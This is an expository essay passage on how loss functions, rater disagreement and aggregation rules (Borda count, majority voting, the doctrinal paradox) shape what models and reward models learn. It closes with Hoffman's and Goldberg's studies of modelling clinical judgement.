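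Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows that when nobody specifies the loss, a perfectly informed forecaster can score worse than one who always gives the same number. In a simulation, three forecasters predict the price of a volatile asset. A statistician knows exactly how the prices arise and always gives the true mean, a pessimist always says 0.05, and an optimist always says 5. The statistician has the lowest squared error, but the pessimist has a lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), and the optimist has the lowest error relative to the forecast. The statistician loses on the last two measures because the mean is the wrong summary for them. Gneiting concludes that whoever requests a "best" prediction must either announce the loss in advance or name the summary they want.

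A model can avoid choosing a single number if it outputs a probability for every possible score. Log loss then charges it −log q(y), where q(y) is the probability it gave to the score y that a rater actually chose. If the raters' proportions are p, the average charge is

$$-\sum_k p_k \log q_k \;=\; H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The first term, the entropy of p, measures how divided the raters are, and the model cannot change it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when q equals p. The best output for the ten raters is therefore their whole distribution: 40% on 0, 20% on 2, 10% on 3, 10% on 9 and 20% on 10. Its average loss is 1.47, using natural logarithms. Spreading the probability equally over all eleven scores gives 2.40. Putting 90% on the most common score and 1% on each of the others gives 2.81, so under log loss this confident prediction is worse than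 a uniform one.

The training data need not contain these proportions, because the expected log loss on one randomly drawn vote equals the loss on the whole distribution. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) tested this on 10,000 small photographs that many people had sorted into ten categories. One network trained on the full proportions for each photograph, and another trained on one vote per photograph, redrawn at random on each pass through the data. Their log losses on held-out photographs were almost the same, 0.510 and 0.505, while a network trained on majority votes had a loss of 0.728. When each drawn vote stayed the same for 50 passes, so that the network trained on only four draws per photograph, the loss rose from 0.50 to 0.67. With unlimited photographs, one vote for each would be enough, but these networks trained on only 8,000.

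Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that when people legitimately disagree, the distribution of answers is "the correct learning target, not a noisy estimate of it". They compared models trained on full distributions with models trained on majority votes in three tasks: sorting hard-to-classify photographs, rating politeness, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Training on distributions brought the models closer to the raters' proportions, lowering the Kullback–Leibler divergence by 32% for photographs, 16% for politeness and 13% for the sentence task. (The abstract gives 32% as the average, but the average of these results is about 20%.) Accuracy against the majority answer rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence task and did not change significantly on the other two.

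These experiments show that a model can learn the distribution with little or no loss of accuracy. They cannot show that the distribution is the correct target, because one of the two methods was optimised for closeness to it. The argument also assumes that people disagree legitimately, but the raw answers include those of people who misread the post, and log loss gives those answers the same weight as any others.

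### A fact about a group

The target distribution depends on which raters the developer chose. Of the ten raters who scored the post, seven gave scores from 0 to 3, with a mean of 1, and three gave 9 or 10, with a mean of 9.7. If the developer had happened to recruit only people like those three, a model trained with squared error would converge to a number near 10. It would fit its target as accurately as the model that outputs 3.6 fits its own.

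The distribution may also describe no member of the group. A proportion of 0.6 could mean that six of ten moderators always remove the post and four never do, or that all ten remove it 60% of the time. The formula in *Judging with Confidence* gives the same p*(x) in both cases, and one vote per moderator is not enough to distinguish them. A platform that used the model's 0.6 to remove such posts at random 60% of the time would imitate the moderators in the second case quite well, but no moderator in the first case behaves that way.

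Reward models have the same problem. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) prove in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* that training a reward model recovers an annotator's underlying distribution of preferences if the annotator chooses according to a particular rule. They warn that this training may work poorly for a group with diverse views.

In most datasets, the proportions for any one item are also very uncertain. According to *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), many language datasets have only three to five raters per comment. With m independent votes, the variance of the observed proportion is p*(1 − p*)/m. If the true proportion is 0.6, the standard error is 0.22 with five votes, which makes an observed majority for "keep" quite likely, and 0.05 with a hundred. A model can reduce this uncertainty by pooling votes across similar posts, much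 as the algorithm for "tall" pools people of similar height. But posts can't be ordered on a single scale, and the data may not show which posts are similar.

### Equally good models that disagree

In Section 1's toy case, four functions fitted three labelled inputs perfectly. Large models are in the same position on a larger scale. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They distinguish this from the better-known problem of misleading data, as when a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. Those marks did predict the label, so any well-trained model would tend to use them. With underspecification, models trained on the same data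 with the same procedure can behave differently in new settings because of something as minor as the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. D'Amour and colleagues found such differences in every field they tested, including medical imaging and language processing.

Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, measured the effect on a task very close to the moderator's. They trained a toxicity detector 40 times, changing only the seed, and kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as the best public model they had found. At least two of the 35 disagreed on 34% of the test items. A single dissenter is enough to count an item in that 34%, so Gomez and colleagues overstate the effect when they compare it to a judge who flips a coin in a third of all cases. Two models picked at random disagreed on 8.3% of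 items, which is still a lot of posts on a large platform. The models disagreed more often where human raters did, but they also disagreed on some posts where the raters were unanimous, so human disagreement does not fully account for theirs.

Reward models diverge more visibly, because developers use them to search for outputs unlike those the raters saw. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each of several tasks and model sizes. On two tasks based on human preferences, the standard deviation of their held-out accuracy was less than one percentage point. Yet two models pretrained with different seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 candidate outputs was best. Some of those candidates may have been nearly tied, but models also gave clearly lower scores to the outputs preferred by a model from a different pretraining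 run. They agreed even less about outputs from a language model trained to score highly on one of them.

Such disagreements can still be settled. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) proves that if two models disagree widely on the population the data come from, at least one of them can be improved. Suppose model A predicts an average removal rate of 70% for some large set of posts and model B predicts 30%. The developer collects votes on posts from that set and finds that moderators remove 40%. A was further off, so the developer lowers its predictions there by 30 points, which reduces its squared error. The developer then looks for another set on which the models differ and repeats the process. Each correction reduces the error by at least a minimum amount, so the process must end, and by then the two models nearly agree on almost every case.

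Roth and colleagues note that this guarantees agreement but not truth, since both models might still be wrong about individual posts in ways that average out. It also covers only posts drawn in the same way as the data. If the platform opens in another country, or teenagers invent a new way of being sarcastic, A and B may disagree again, and the old votes cannot show which is better. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) similarly argue in *Predicting is not Understanding* that performance on familiar data cannot identify the best model for unfamiliar data without further assumptions.

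Averaging many models gives steadier outputs but does not remove this limit. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) show in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* that as the ensemble grows, its results approach those of the average model the training procedure would produce. That average depends on the procedure as well as the raters, and Banerjee and colleagues point out that models can agree and all be wrong.

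### Are all statistical targets relative?

A statistician might not be surprised that these targets are relative. An unemployment rate depends on who counts as looking for work, and a country's mean income differs from its median. Roth and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with the chance that a woman named Alice will die within a year, which changes depending on whether we group her with people of her age, people with her blood pressure or people in her job. Insurers still estimate such chances, and their estimates can be good or bad.

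Human judgements are easier to study than the weather in one respect, because a developer can show the same post to a thousand moderators and so measure its target distribution directly. Each day's weather happens only once. Roth and colleagues illustrate the problem this causes by imagining two worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God has already picked half the days at random and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest. No record of the weather could distinguish the two worlds.

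I think this reply defeats the claim that there is nothing for the model to converge to.

It is less successful against the worry about choosing a target. If an insurer groups Alice badly, later deaths will show that its predictions were worse than a rival's. A platform that trains on one group of moderators has no such check, because a model of another group's answers would have different outputs and both could be perfectly accurate about their own groups. More votes can't show whether 3.6, 2 or 0 is the right summary of the ten scores either. This hardly matters if the platform only wants to know what most of its moderators would do, because it can read that from the proportion. But if it wants to know whether the post is insulting enough to remove, someone still has to decide whose answers count and how to weigh them.

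New cases also remain difficult. A post that uses last week's new slang has a target distribution, since the developer could show it to the same thousand moderators and record their answers. Until someone does, a low loss on older posts is weak evidence that the model's output even roughly matches that distribution.

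## How do the question and the way answers are combined change what is learned?

A target distribution describes how a particular group of people answers a particular question. The developer picks the question and then usually combines the answers into one label or score per item because, for example, a post has to either stay up or come down. The choice of question and the way answers are combined can each change what the model learns, even if the posts and raters stay the same.

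### Asking about the facts or about the rule

Suppose a forum bans comments that are threatening, obscene or hostile to a group. Its developers could show raters the rule and ask whether each comment breaks it. Or they could ask only whether a comment has each of these features, and let a program apply the rule. Labels for features look more objective, and developers can reuse them when the rule changes. Logically, both methods should give the same verdicts.

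In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether the way a question is asked changes people's judgements. They wrote four rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and a set of forum guidelines. Each rule listed three features, any one of which was a violation. The pet code, for instance, excluded dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. For each rule, they gathered 2,000 images or comments and collected 20 people's judgements of every item under each way of asking. The study involved 3,373 crowd workers from the United States and Canada.

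One group said whether each of the three features was present, without being told about any rule. If a person ticked at least one feature, the researchers counted the item as a violation for that person. Another group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and ticked the features that justified their answer.

People who saw only the features produced more violation labels than people who had read the rule. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and under 8 points for clothing and comments. For 11 of the 12 features, knowing the rule also made raters less likely to say that the feature was present. The two methods gave significantly different labels to 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, and to 63% of the meals whose features raters disagreed about.

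Part of the gap in verdicts comes from the arithmetic of combining ticks. If raters tick each of three features 15% of the time instead of 10%, and the ticks are independent, the share of items with at least one tick rises from 27% to 39%. But that does not explain why people ticked more features.

Missing context does not seem to explain the gap either. Balagopalan and colleagues told another group of raters what the features were for, such as judging whether a dog would be out of place in a small indoor space, and they still differed from those who applied the rule. Whether the question asked about violation or compliance made no significant difference, and neither did whether people gave their verdict before or after their reasons. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that raters give an item the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm somebody. If so, the raters were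 applying a loss of their own, like the platform in the previous section that counted a wrongful removal double. The study also released the jobs for each condition in successive batches instead of assigning workers strictly at random, and judging by the rule took longer and paid slightly more. Different workers or greater care could therefore account for some of the gap, though it ran in the same direction for all four rules.

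The difference between the labels also appeared in models trained on them. Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them against the verdicts of people who had read the rule. Classifiers trained on feature labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from adding 20% to 40% noise to the training labels, or from discarding 50% to 95% of the data. The loss was less certain for comments, where results varied a good deal between training runs. The researchers had picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so the gap would probably be smaller on an ordinary stream of posts.

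This test treats the rule-based verdicts as correct, so it can't show that they are the better reading of the rule. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether a judge should settle the facts first and then apply the rule, or reach a verdict and then give reasons. But a platform that wants to reproduce its moderators' decisions to remove posts would be training on answers to a different question if it used feature labels. Collecting more feature labels would not fix the mismatch, and testing on held-out labels of the same kind would not reveal it.

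### Turning comparisons into scores

For reward models, the question is usually which of two replies is better. Developers turn the answers into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. (The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had used the same idea in 1929 to rank players in tournaments.) It assumes that each reply a has a score u(a), and that a rater prefers a to b with probability

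$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}$$

When two replies have equal scores, each wins half the time. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring reply a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

There is only one score per reply, so the model treats all disagreement as noise around a shared scale. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when that is false. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model does not see, such as who the rater is, what mood they are in or which instructions they received. They prove that training then ranks replies by their Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century French voting theorist:

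$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here 𝒜 is the set of replies, and p(a, b) is the proportion of choices between a and b that favour a. A reply counts as tying with itself. The Borda count is a reply's average chance of beating another reply.

The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, no small change to reply a's score can improve the fit. The wins the model predicts for a, added up over all opponents, must therefore equal the wins a actually gets. A higher score always means more predicted wins against the same opponents, so the reply with more actual wins must have the higher score. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair shown equally often, and a reward model that can give each reply any score.

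The Borda count ignores how much each rater cares. Suppose raters value two replies, A and B, as follows.

| Share of raters | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5 | 0.6 | B |
| 20% | 1 | 0 | A |
| Mean value | 0.60 | 0.48 | |

A has the higher mean, but B wins 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores B higher by log 4, or about 1.39. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out that a chatbot trained on such scores, with no penalty for drifting from its original behaviour, will always give the top-scoring reply. Here that reply is B, so the 20% who prefer A would never see it.

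Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which is American financial aid for low-income students. For the poorer minority, that information may determine whether they can afford college. Training on comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave out the grant.

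A better algorithm could not fix this using the same data. Suppose the 20% valued A at 0.6 and B at 0.5. B would then have the higher mean, 0.58 against 0.52, but every rater would make the same choices as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by mean value from comparisons alone. Asking raters to score each reply and training with squared error would recover the mean, if all raters used the scale the same way.

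Inconsistent raters can help the reply with the higher mean value win. Suppose each rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula individually. Raters in the majority, who barely care, choose B only 52.5% of the time, while those in the minority choose A 73% of the time. A then wins 52.6% of all comparisons, because raters who care more choose their preferred reply more reliably. If raters' choices become slightly more than five times as sensitive to differences in value, B wins again. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys a general result of this kind. For three or more replies, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable mean value and the mean value of the reply with the highest Borda count grows at least in proportion to how decisively raters choose.

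It's debatable whether developers should want the mean. It requires a common unit for different people's values, and it gives more say to people who feel strongly about everything. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda count gives each rater the same weight in every comparison. It tends to favour replies that most people find acceptable over replies that divide them, though critics say it rewards blandness.

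### Which other replies are on the list

The Borda count is not majority rule either. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three replies, here called X, Y and Z.

| Share of raters | Value of X | Value of Y | Value of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |

X beats Y and Z with 60% of the vote in each case, and it has the highest mean value. Yet Y has the highest Borda count, 0.60 against 0.57 for X, because it beats Z with 90% of the vote. Without Z on the list, X would have the highest Borda count.

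X would also come first if the developer took a majority vote on each pair before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems do this, treating the size of the majority as noise. This changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many head-to-head contests they win. The winner changes even though the raters, replies and loss stay the same.

The effect of Z matters in practice because developers usually get the replies from a language model, which may produce the same answer in several wordings. Each near-copy of Z is another reply that Y easily beats. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to replies that resemble many others, though someone then has to decide when two replies are similar enough to count as one. Raters could also exploit Z. If slightly more than 10% of all raters, drawn from those who like X best,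 falsely said that Z was better than Y, X would overtake Y.

A real reward model cannot set each reply's score independently, because the same parameters produce all the scores. As a result, it can violate even unanimity, the requirement that a reply everyone prefers should score higher. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows this with a single rater. In a version of its example about replies, the rater cares a lot about accuracy and a little about politeness. Reply A is much more polite than reply B and equally accurate. Reply C is very slightly more accurate than B and very slightly less polite. The rater likes A best and B least. The reward model scores replies by a weighted sum of the two qualities, and the total size of its weights is fixed. Two of the three comparisons involve a large difference in politeness, so the best fit puts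 nearly all the weight on politeness. The model then ranks B above C, even though the only rater prefers C.

Disagreement among several raters can limit the weights in much the same way. Earlier work showed that weighted sums can violate unanimity, and Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible reward models can too, including polynomials of any fixed degree and some simple neural networks. The proofs use specially constructed cases, so they do not show how often this happens in practice. Hollender and Kraiczy also prove that, under some further assumptions, a weighted sum respects unanimity when the differences between compared options are equally large and cover all directions evenly. The developer's choice of which pairs to show raters is therefore part of how the answers are combined.

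### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy that they call distributional preference learning. The reward model gives each reply a distribution of scores. In one version it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and training uses the probability that a random draw for one reply exceeds a random draw for the other:

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2 + \sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

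Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version spreads the probability over ten fixed scores. A wide distribution should indicate that something other than the reply's text affects how people judge it.

They tested this on comparisons that Anthropic had collected, half labelled for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The harmlessness half consisted mostly of harmful requests, so a reward model could predict the criterion from the request. To hide the criterion, the researchers used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, to relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. These labels were rough. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the human raters, its labels matched theirs 63% of the time.

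The researchers then took 187 pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get around a chatbot's safety training. Each pair had one safe reply and one harmful one. The "cautious" models in the table rank each reply by the first percentile of its score distribution, so a reply ranks high only if its score is good even in nearly the worst case.

| Reward model | Trained on | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
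|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution did not help by itself, as the model preferred the harmful reply slightly more often. The improvement came from using the distribution cautiously. The best result amounts to 25 harmful choices, compared with 47 for the ordinary model, though accuracy on helpfulness fell by two points. Siththaranjan and colleagues only scored existing replies, so they did not show that a chatbot trained on these scores would be safer.

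The distributions did help to detect the mixture. In the version with a mean and deviation, differences between replies accounted for 0.89 of the variation in scores on helpfulness data, 0.77 on harmlessness data and 0.53 on both together. But in the version with ten scores, the proportion was already 0.53 on harmlessness data alone, so no single threshold shows that a dataset mixes criteria.

Even with this remedy, comparisons still do not reveal how much people care, so the distributions depend on the shape the developer assumes. The formula also treats the scores of two replies as independent draws, although the same rater, with the same tastes, judges both. Ranking by the first percentile is another aggregation rule, one that gives something close to a veto to whichever criterion gives a reply the lowest score. That is reasonable for instructions on committing a crime, but it would work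 badly for a contested political question, where every reply draws strong objections from someone.

Collecting slightly more information from each rater may help more. One comparison per rater cannot distinguish indifference from a split between two opposed camps, but Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater are enough, under certain conditions, to recover the mix of views in the population. How long people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

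### Majority labels that break everyone's rule

Majority voting has another problem when the questions are connected. Suppose the platform removes a post only if it is insulting and aimed at a person. Three raters consider the post "Whatever you say, boss." One thinks it mocks the advice, not the stranger who gave it, and another thinks it is aimed at the stranger but friendly.

| | Insulting? | Aimed at a person? | Remove? |
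|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Rater 2 | yes | no | no |
| Rater 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every rater follows the policy, but the majority labels violate it. A model that learned all three columns perfectly would label the post insulting and aimed at a person but still keep it, which is an error under the policy that no rater made.

Legal scholars first noticed this pattern, the doctrinal paradox, in courts with several judges. A majority may find that there was a valid contract and a majority may find that the defendant's conduct breached it, while only one judge in three finds both and so holds the defendant liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, prove that the fault does not lie with majority voting in particular. They consider any method that turns individual judgements into collective ones and meets three conditions:

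- **Universal domain:** the method accepts every possible combination of raters' judgements, as long as each rater's own judgements are complete and logically coherent.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which rater gave which set of answers.
- **Systematicity:** the collective answer to a question depends only on the raters' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

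No such method can guarantee collective judgements that are complete, consistent and deductively closed. The group sometimes has to leave a question unanswered, accept both a statement and its negation, or reject something that follows from what it accepts.

The table above nearly proves this for three raters. Exactly two raters accept each of the statements "the post is insulting", "the post is aimed at a person" and "the post is not both", so anonymity and systematicity require the group to treat all three alike. Accepting them all is contradictory, and so is rejecting them all, because the group would then be saying that the post is not insulting and also that it is both insulting and aimed at a person. List and Pettit extend the argument to any group of two or more. Using a different threshold, such as a two-thirds majority, does not avoid the problem as long as the conditions hold.

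How often this happens is less clear. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) notes that nobody has established whether it is a significant concern in practice. A rough calculation suggests it could matter for borderline posts. If three raters answered each question by tossing a coin, the pattern in the table would appear 9% of the time. With very many such raters, it would appear 25% of the time, so adding raters would not solve the problem. On clear posts, where nearly everyone agrees, it would be rare.

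Whether majority voting gives consistent answers also depends on how the raters differ. List and Pettit describe a case in which it does. Suppose an odd number of raters can be arranged in a line so that, for every question, those who answer yes are all on one side. The majority's answers then match those of the person in the middle, so they are consistent because that person's are. Moderators who differ only in general strictness would line up like this. The majority's answers can be inconsistent when one moderator is strict about tone and another about who the target is.

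When any one feature is enough to break a rule, combining answers feature by feature can cause the opposite error, missing a violation that every rater sees. If one rater finds a comment only threatening, another only obscene and a third only hostile, a majority vote marks each feature as absent, although all three raters think the comment breaks the rule. Balagopalan and colleagues avoided this by applying the rule to each person's answers before combining them. A developer who took the majority on each feature first would add this error to the distortion that Balagopalan and colleagues measured.

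### Choosing a rule openly

A platform can avoid List and Pettit's result by giving up one of the conditions, and each choice leads to a different model. It can take majorities on "insulting" and "aimed at a person" and apply the policy to those answers, which gives up systematicity. "Whatever you say, boss" is then removed, although two of the three raters would keep it. It can have one senior moderator resolve conflicts, which gives up anonymity. Or it can give up completeness and act only on large majorities. List and Pettit show that, for three connected questions, requiring support from more than two-thirds of raters is enough to prevent contradictions. In the example, no answer has that much support, so the platform would have no label.

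Training on the full distribution of answers only postpones the choice of how to combine them, because the platform still has to keep or remove each post and a chatbot still has to give one reply. The chatbot can pick replies at random in suitable proportions. Halpern and colleagues describe a method, Nash learning from human feedback, that does this when majority preferences form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. This method is also an aggregation rule, and in the earlier example with two replies, where 80% of raters chose B, it would give B every time.

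No rule for combining answers is neutral, so it is better to choose one deliberately and state which it is. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) makes this practical by designing losses that correspond to different voting rules, so that a developer can choose a rule and train for it. The impossibility results show that every rule fails somewhere, but some failures do much less harm than others in a given setting. *The doctrinal paradox* (2018) argues that no rule for committees avoids the paradox, but that one can still identify the best rule after stating how the members behave and what counts as good performance. For instance, a platform that has to give users reasons for removing their posts should probably have its moderators vote on the reasons. A platform that mainly wants to follow its moderators' verdicts should ask for verdicts, but it should not then claim that a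 majority supports any particular reason.

One could object that most of this is unnecessary, because standard training works well on tasks where people largely agree. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a similar result, that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by mean value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every reply. The choice of rule matters most where groups of people want different things, so a developer could reasonably concentrate on those cases.

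Publishing the rule could also help people game it, although raters who know how reward models work can already do so under the Borda count. A more serious worry is that talk of voting makes the outcome sound more legitimate than it is. The raters are usually hired by a company, not elected or drawn at random from the users. A fair rule for combining their answers does not help the low-income students if none of them is among the raters.

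## Does predicting people's decisions show how they make them?

Suppose a platform has settled whose answers count and how to combine them, and its model now accurately predicts the moderators' decisions on new posts. That accuracy doesn't by itself show that the model reaches its answers in the same way as the moderators. Psychologists faced the same issue decades ago, when they found that simple formulas could predict the judgements of trained clinicians.

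### A clinician as a weighted sum

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, set out to describe how a clinician gets from information about a patient to a judgement. Each judge in these studies saw a profile of scores for each person and nothing else. The simplest description is a linear model, which treats the judgement J as a weighted sum of the scores X₁ to X_k:

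$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{k} A_i X_i$$

Linear regression finds the weights A_i that bring the sum as close as possible to the judgements the person actually gave.

Two of the judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information. The weighted sum had a correlation of .948 with the ratings of Judge 15 and .829 with those of Judge 18, where 1 would be a perfect fit. But no formula could be expected to reach 1, because the judges did not fully agree with themselves. When they rated the same profiles again several days later, Judge 15's two sets of ratings correlated at .876 and Judge 18's at .836. To estimate how well the formula fits the consistent part of each person's judgement, Hoffman divided the fit by the square root of this reliability:

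$$\frac{.948}{\sqrt{.876}} \approx 1.01 \qquad\qquad \frac{.829}{\sqrt{.836}} \approx .907$$

The first result is slightly above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation and reflects error in the estimates. Hoffman reports it as "1.00+". A weighted sum therefore seems to capture everything consistent about Judge 15. For Judge 18, the square of .907 is .823, which leaves 17.7% of the consistent variation unexplained. (The same reasoning lies behind the human ceiling for machine-learning models.)

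Hoffman also asked the judges to divide 100 points among the pieces of information by how much each mattered to them. Judge 18's points agreed closely with the weights from the regression. Judge 15's agreed less well, even though the formula predicted Judge 15's ratings almost perfectly.

The gap between self-description and formula was most striking for D, a counselling psychologist who rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. In an interview, D said that extreme scores mattered most and that some scores mattered only in pairs. For instance, liking for change and liking for company affected the rating only if both were very high or very low. Hoffman built a formula from this description, multiplying the paired scores together and giving extra weight to extremes. Its results correlated .88 with D's ratings, while a plain weighted sum of the scores correlated .91.

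Hoffman suggests that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are. That may be true of D, but the .88 also depends on Hoffman's translation, and multiplying two scores is only one way to express "unless both are quite high". Hoffman warns against generalising from one psychologist, but Lin and colleagues found a similar result decades later, when giving a language model experts' written criteria made it worse at imitating most of those experts.

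### Same chemistry, different crystal

Hoffman did not conclude that D mentally added up weighted scores. Imagine a judge whose decisions fit the first of these formulas:

$$J = X + Y \qquad\qquad J = \sqrt{X^2 + Y^2 + 2XY}$$

The expression under the root is (X + Y)², so the second formula gives the same answer as the first whenever X + Y is not negative. One person might add two numbers while another squares them, combines the results and takes a root, and they would reach identical judgements. Hoffman concluded that even perfect prediction would not justify a claim to have discovered the mental process.

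A wider range of cases can distinguish between some competing explanations. If X is −3 and Y is 1, the first formula gives −2 and the second gives 2. But other procedures, such as starting at X and counting up or down by Y, would always give the same answer as the first formula.

Hoffman took a name for this situation from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, so chemical analysis gives the same formula for each, but their atoms are arranged differently. Aragonite can slowly turn into calcite, and mineralogists call the altered crystal a paramorph. A paramorphic model reproduces a person's judgements but does not necessarily copy the mental steps behind them. Hoffman thought this was enough for scientific purposes. It is certainly enough for a platform that only wants to forecast how many posts its moderators will remove next week.

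The weights in such a model are easy to over-interpret. In one of Hoffman's examples, a score correlates .4 with the judgement, and a second score correlates .707 with the first but not at all with the judgement. Regression gives them weights of .80 and −.57. The second score would get that weight even if the judge had never seen it, because it helps cancel irrelevant variation in the first. Hoffman therefore preferred "relative weights", which are 1 and 0 in this example. They are calculated by multiplying each regression weight by the score's own correlation with the judgement, then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

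### When the formula beats the clinician

Unlike a person, a formula always gives the same answer to the same test scores. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tested whether this consistency could make a model of a clinician more accurate than the clinician. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated how psychotic each of 861 psychiatric patients seemed, using only the patient's scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Hospitals and clinics had diagnosed each patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of 11 scores to each psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses.

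A clinician's validity, r_a, is the correlation between that clinician's ratings and the actual diagnoses. The lens model equation, which Goldberg took from earlier work by Kenneth Hammond and others, splits it into two parts:

$$r_a = G\,R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1 - R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1 - R_s^2}$$

R_e measures how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnoses, and R_s measures how well a weighted sum predicts the clinician's ratings. G is the correlation between those two sums, so it is high if the clinician weights the right scores. C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive if the clinician responds to patterns that are relevant to the diagnosis but that no weighted sum can capture.

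The model of the clinician is a weighted sum, so its R_s is 1 and the second part is zero. Its validity is G × R_e, which for the typical clinician is .68 × .46 = .31. The clinician's own R_s of .77 reduces this to .24, and the second part, with a C of .08, adds back about .05. (The total is .29 rather than the .28 Goldberg reports because the inputs are rounded averages over 29 people.) The clinicians lost more validity by departing from their own formulas than they gained from recognising patterns.

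| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum fitted to the diagnoses themselves | .46 |
| Average rating of all 29 clinicians | .35 |
| Model of that average rating | .33 |
| Model of the typical clinician | .31 |
| Typical clinician | .28 |

The models were more accurate than 25 of the 29 clinicians, although usually by a small margin. Goldberg's explanation is that models gain by removing inconsistency. Averaging the clinicians' ratings should also remove most of their random errors, and the model of the average did no better than the average itself, which supports his explanation. However, the models' advantage varied across patient samples. Goldberg marks only three of the seven samples as uncontaminated, presumably because the questionnaire might have influenced the diagnosis in the others. The typical model did better than the typical clinician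 in two of those three and worse in the third.

These results do not show that clinicians think in weighted sums. C was positive in six of the seven samples, so the clinicians were probably responding to something real that their formulas missed. Goldberg describes an earlier experiment in which people learned a rule about combinations of size, shape and colour. The right answers correlated .84 with one person's judgements and .89 with a weighted sum fitted to those judgements, even though the experimenters had designed the rule not to be a weighted sum. A model can therefore outperform the person it was fitted to even if it has the wrong form. Goldberg says psychologists had used such models "probably somewhat inappropriately" to explain how clinicians combine information.

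Goldberg recommended the method for decisions whose outcomes nobody has recorded, because random error can only reduce accuracy. That is a good argument if the decisions have correct answers. Suppose a formula fitted to one moderator's decisions would keep "Whatever you say, boss", but the moderator removes it. The moderator may be tired, or may have noticed that the same user mocked the same stranger twice last week, which the formula's inputs don't include. With the psychiatric patients, the diagnoses showed that ignoring such departures from the formula improved accuracy on balance. There is no comparable check for insults, so replacing the moderator with the formula would make removals more consistent, but nobody could tell whether they were more accurate.

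Consistency may be valuable anyway, since users can reasonably complain if the platform treats identical posts differently. The platform could also ask the moderator to judge each post many times and check whether the formula matches the usual verdict better than a single decision does. A better match would show that the formula removes noise, but the test would still measure agreement with the moderator.

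### What a weighted sum can hide

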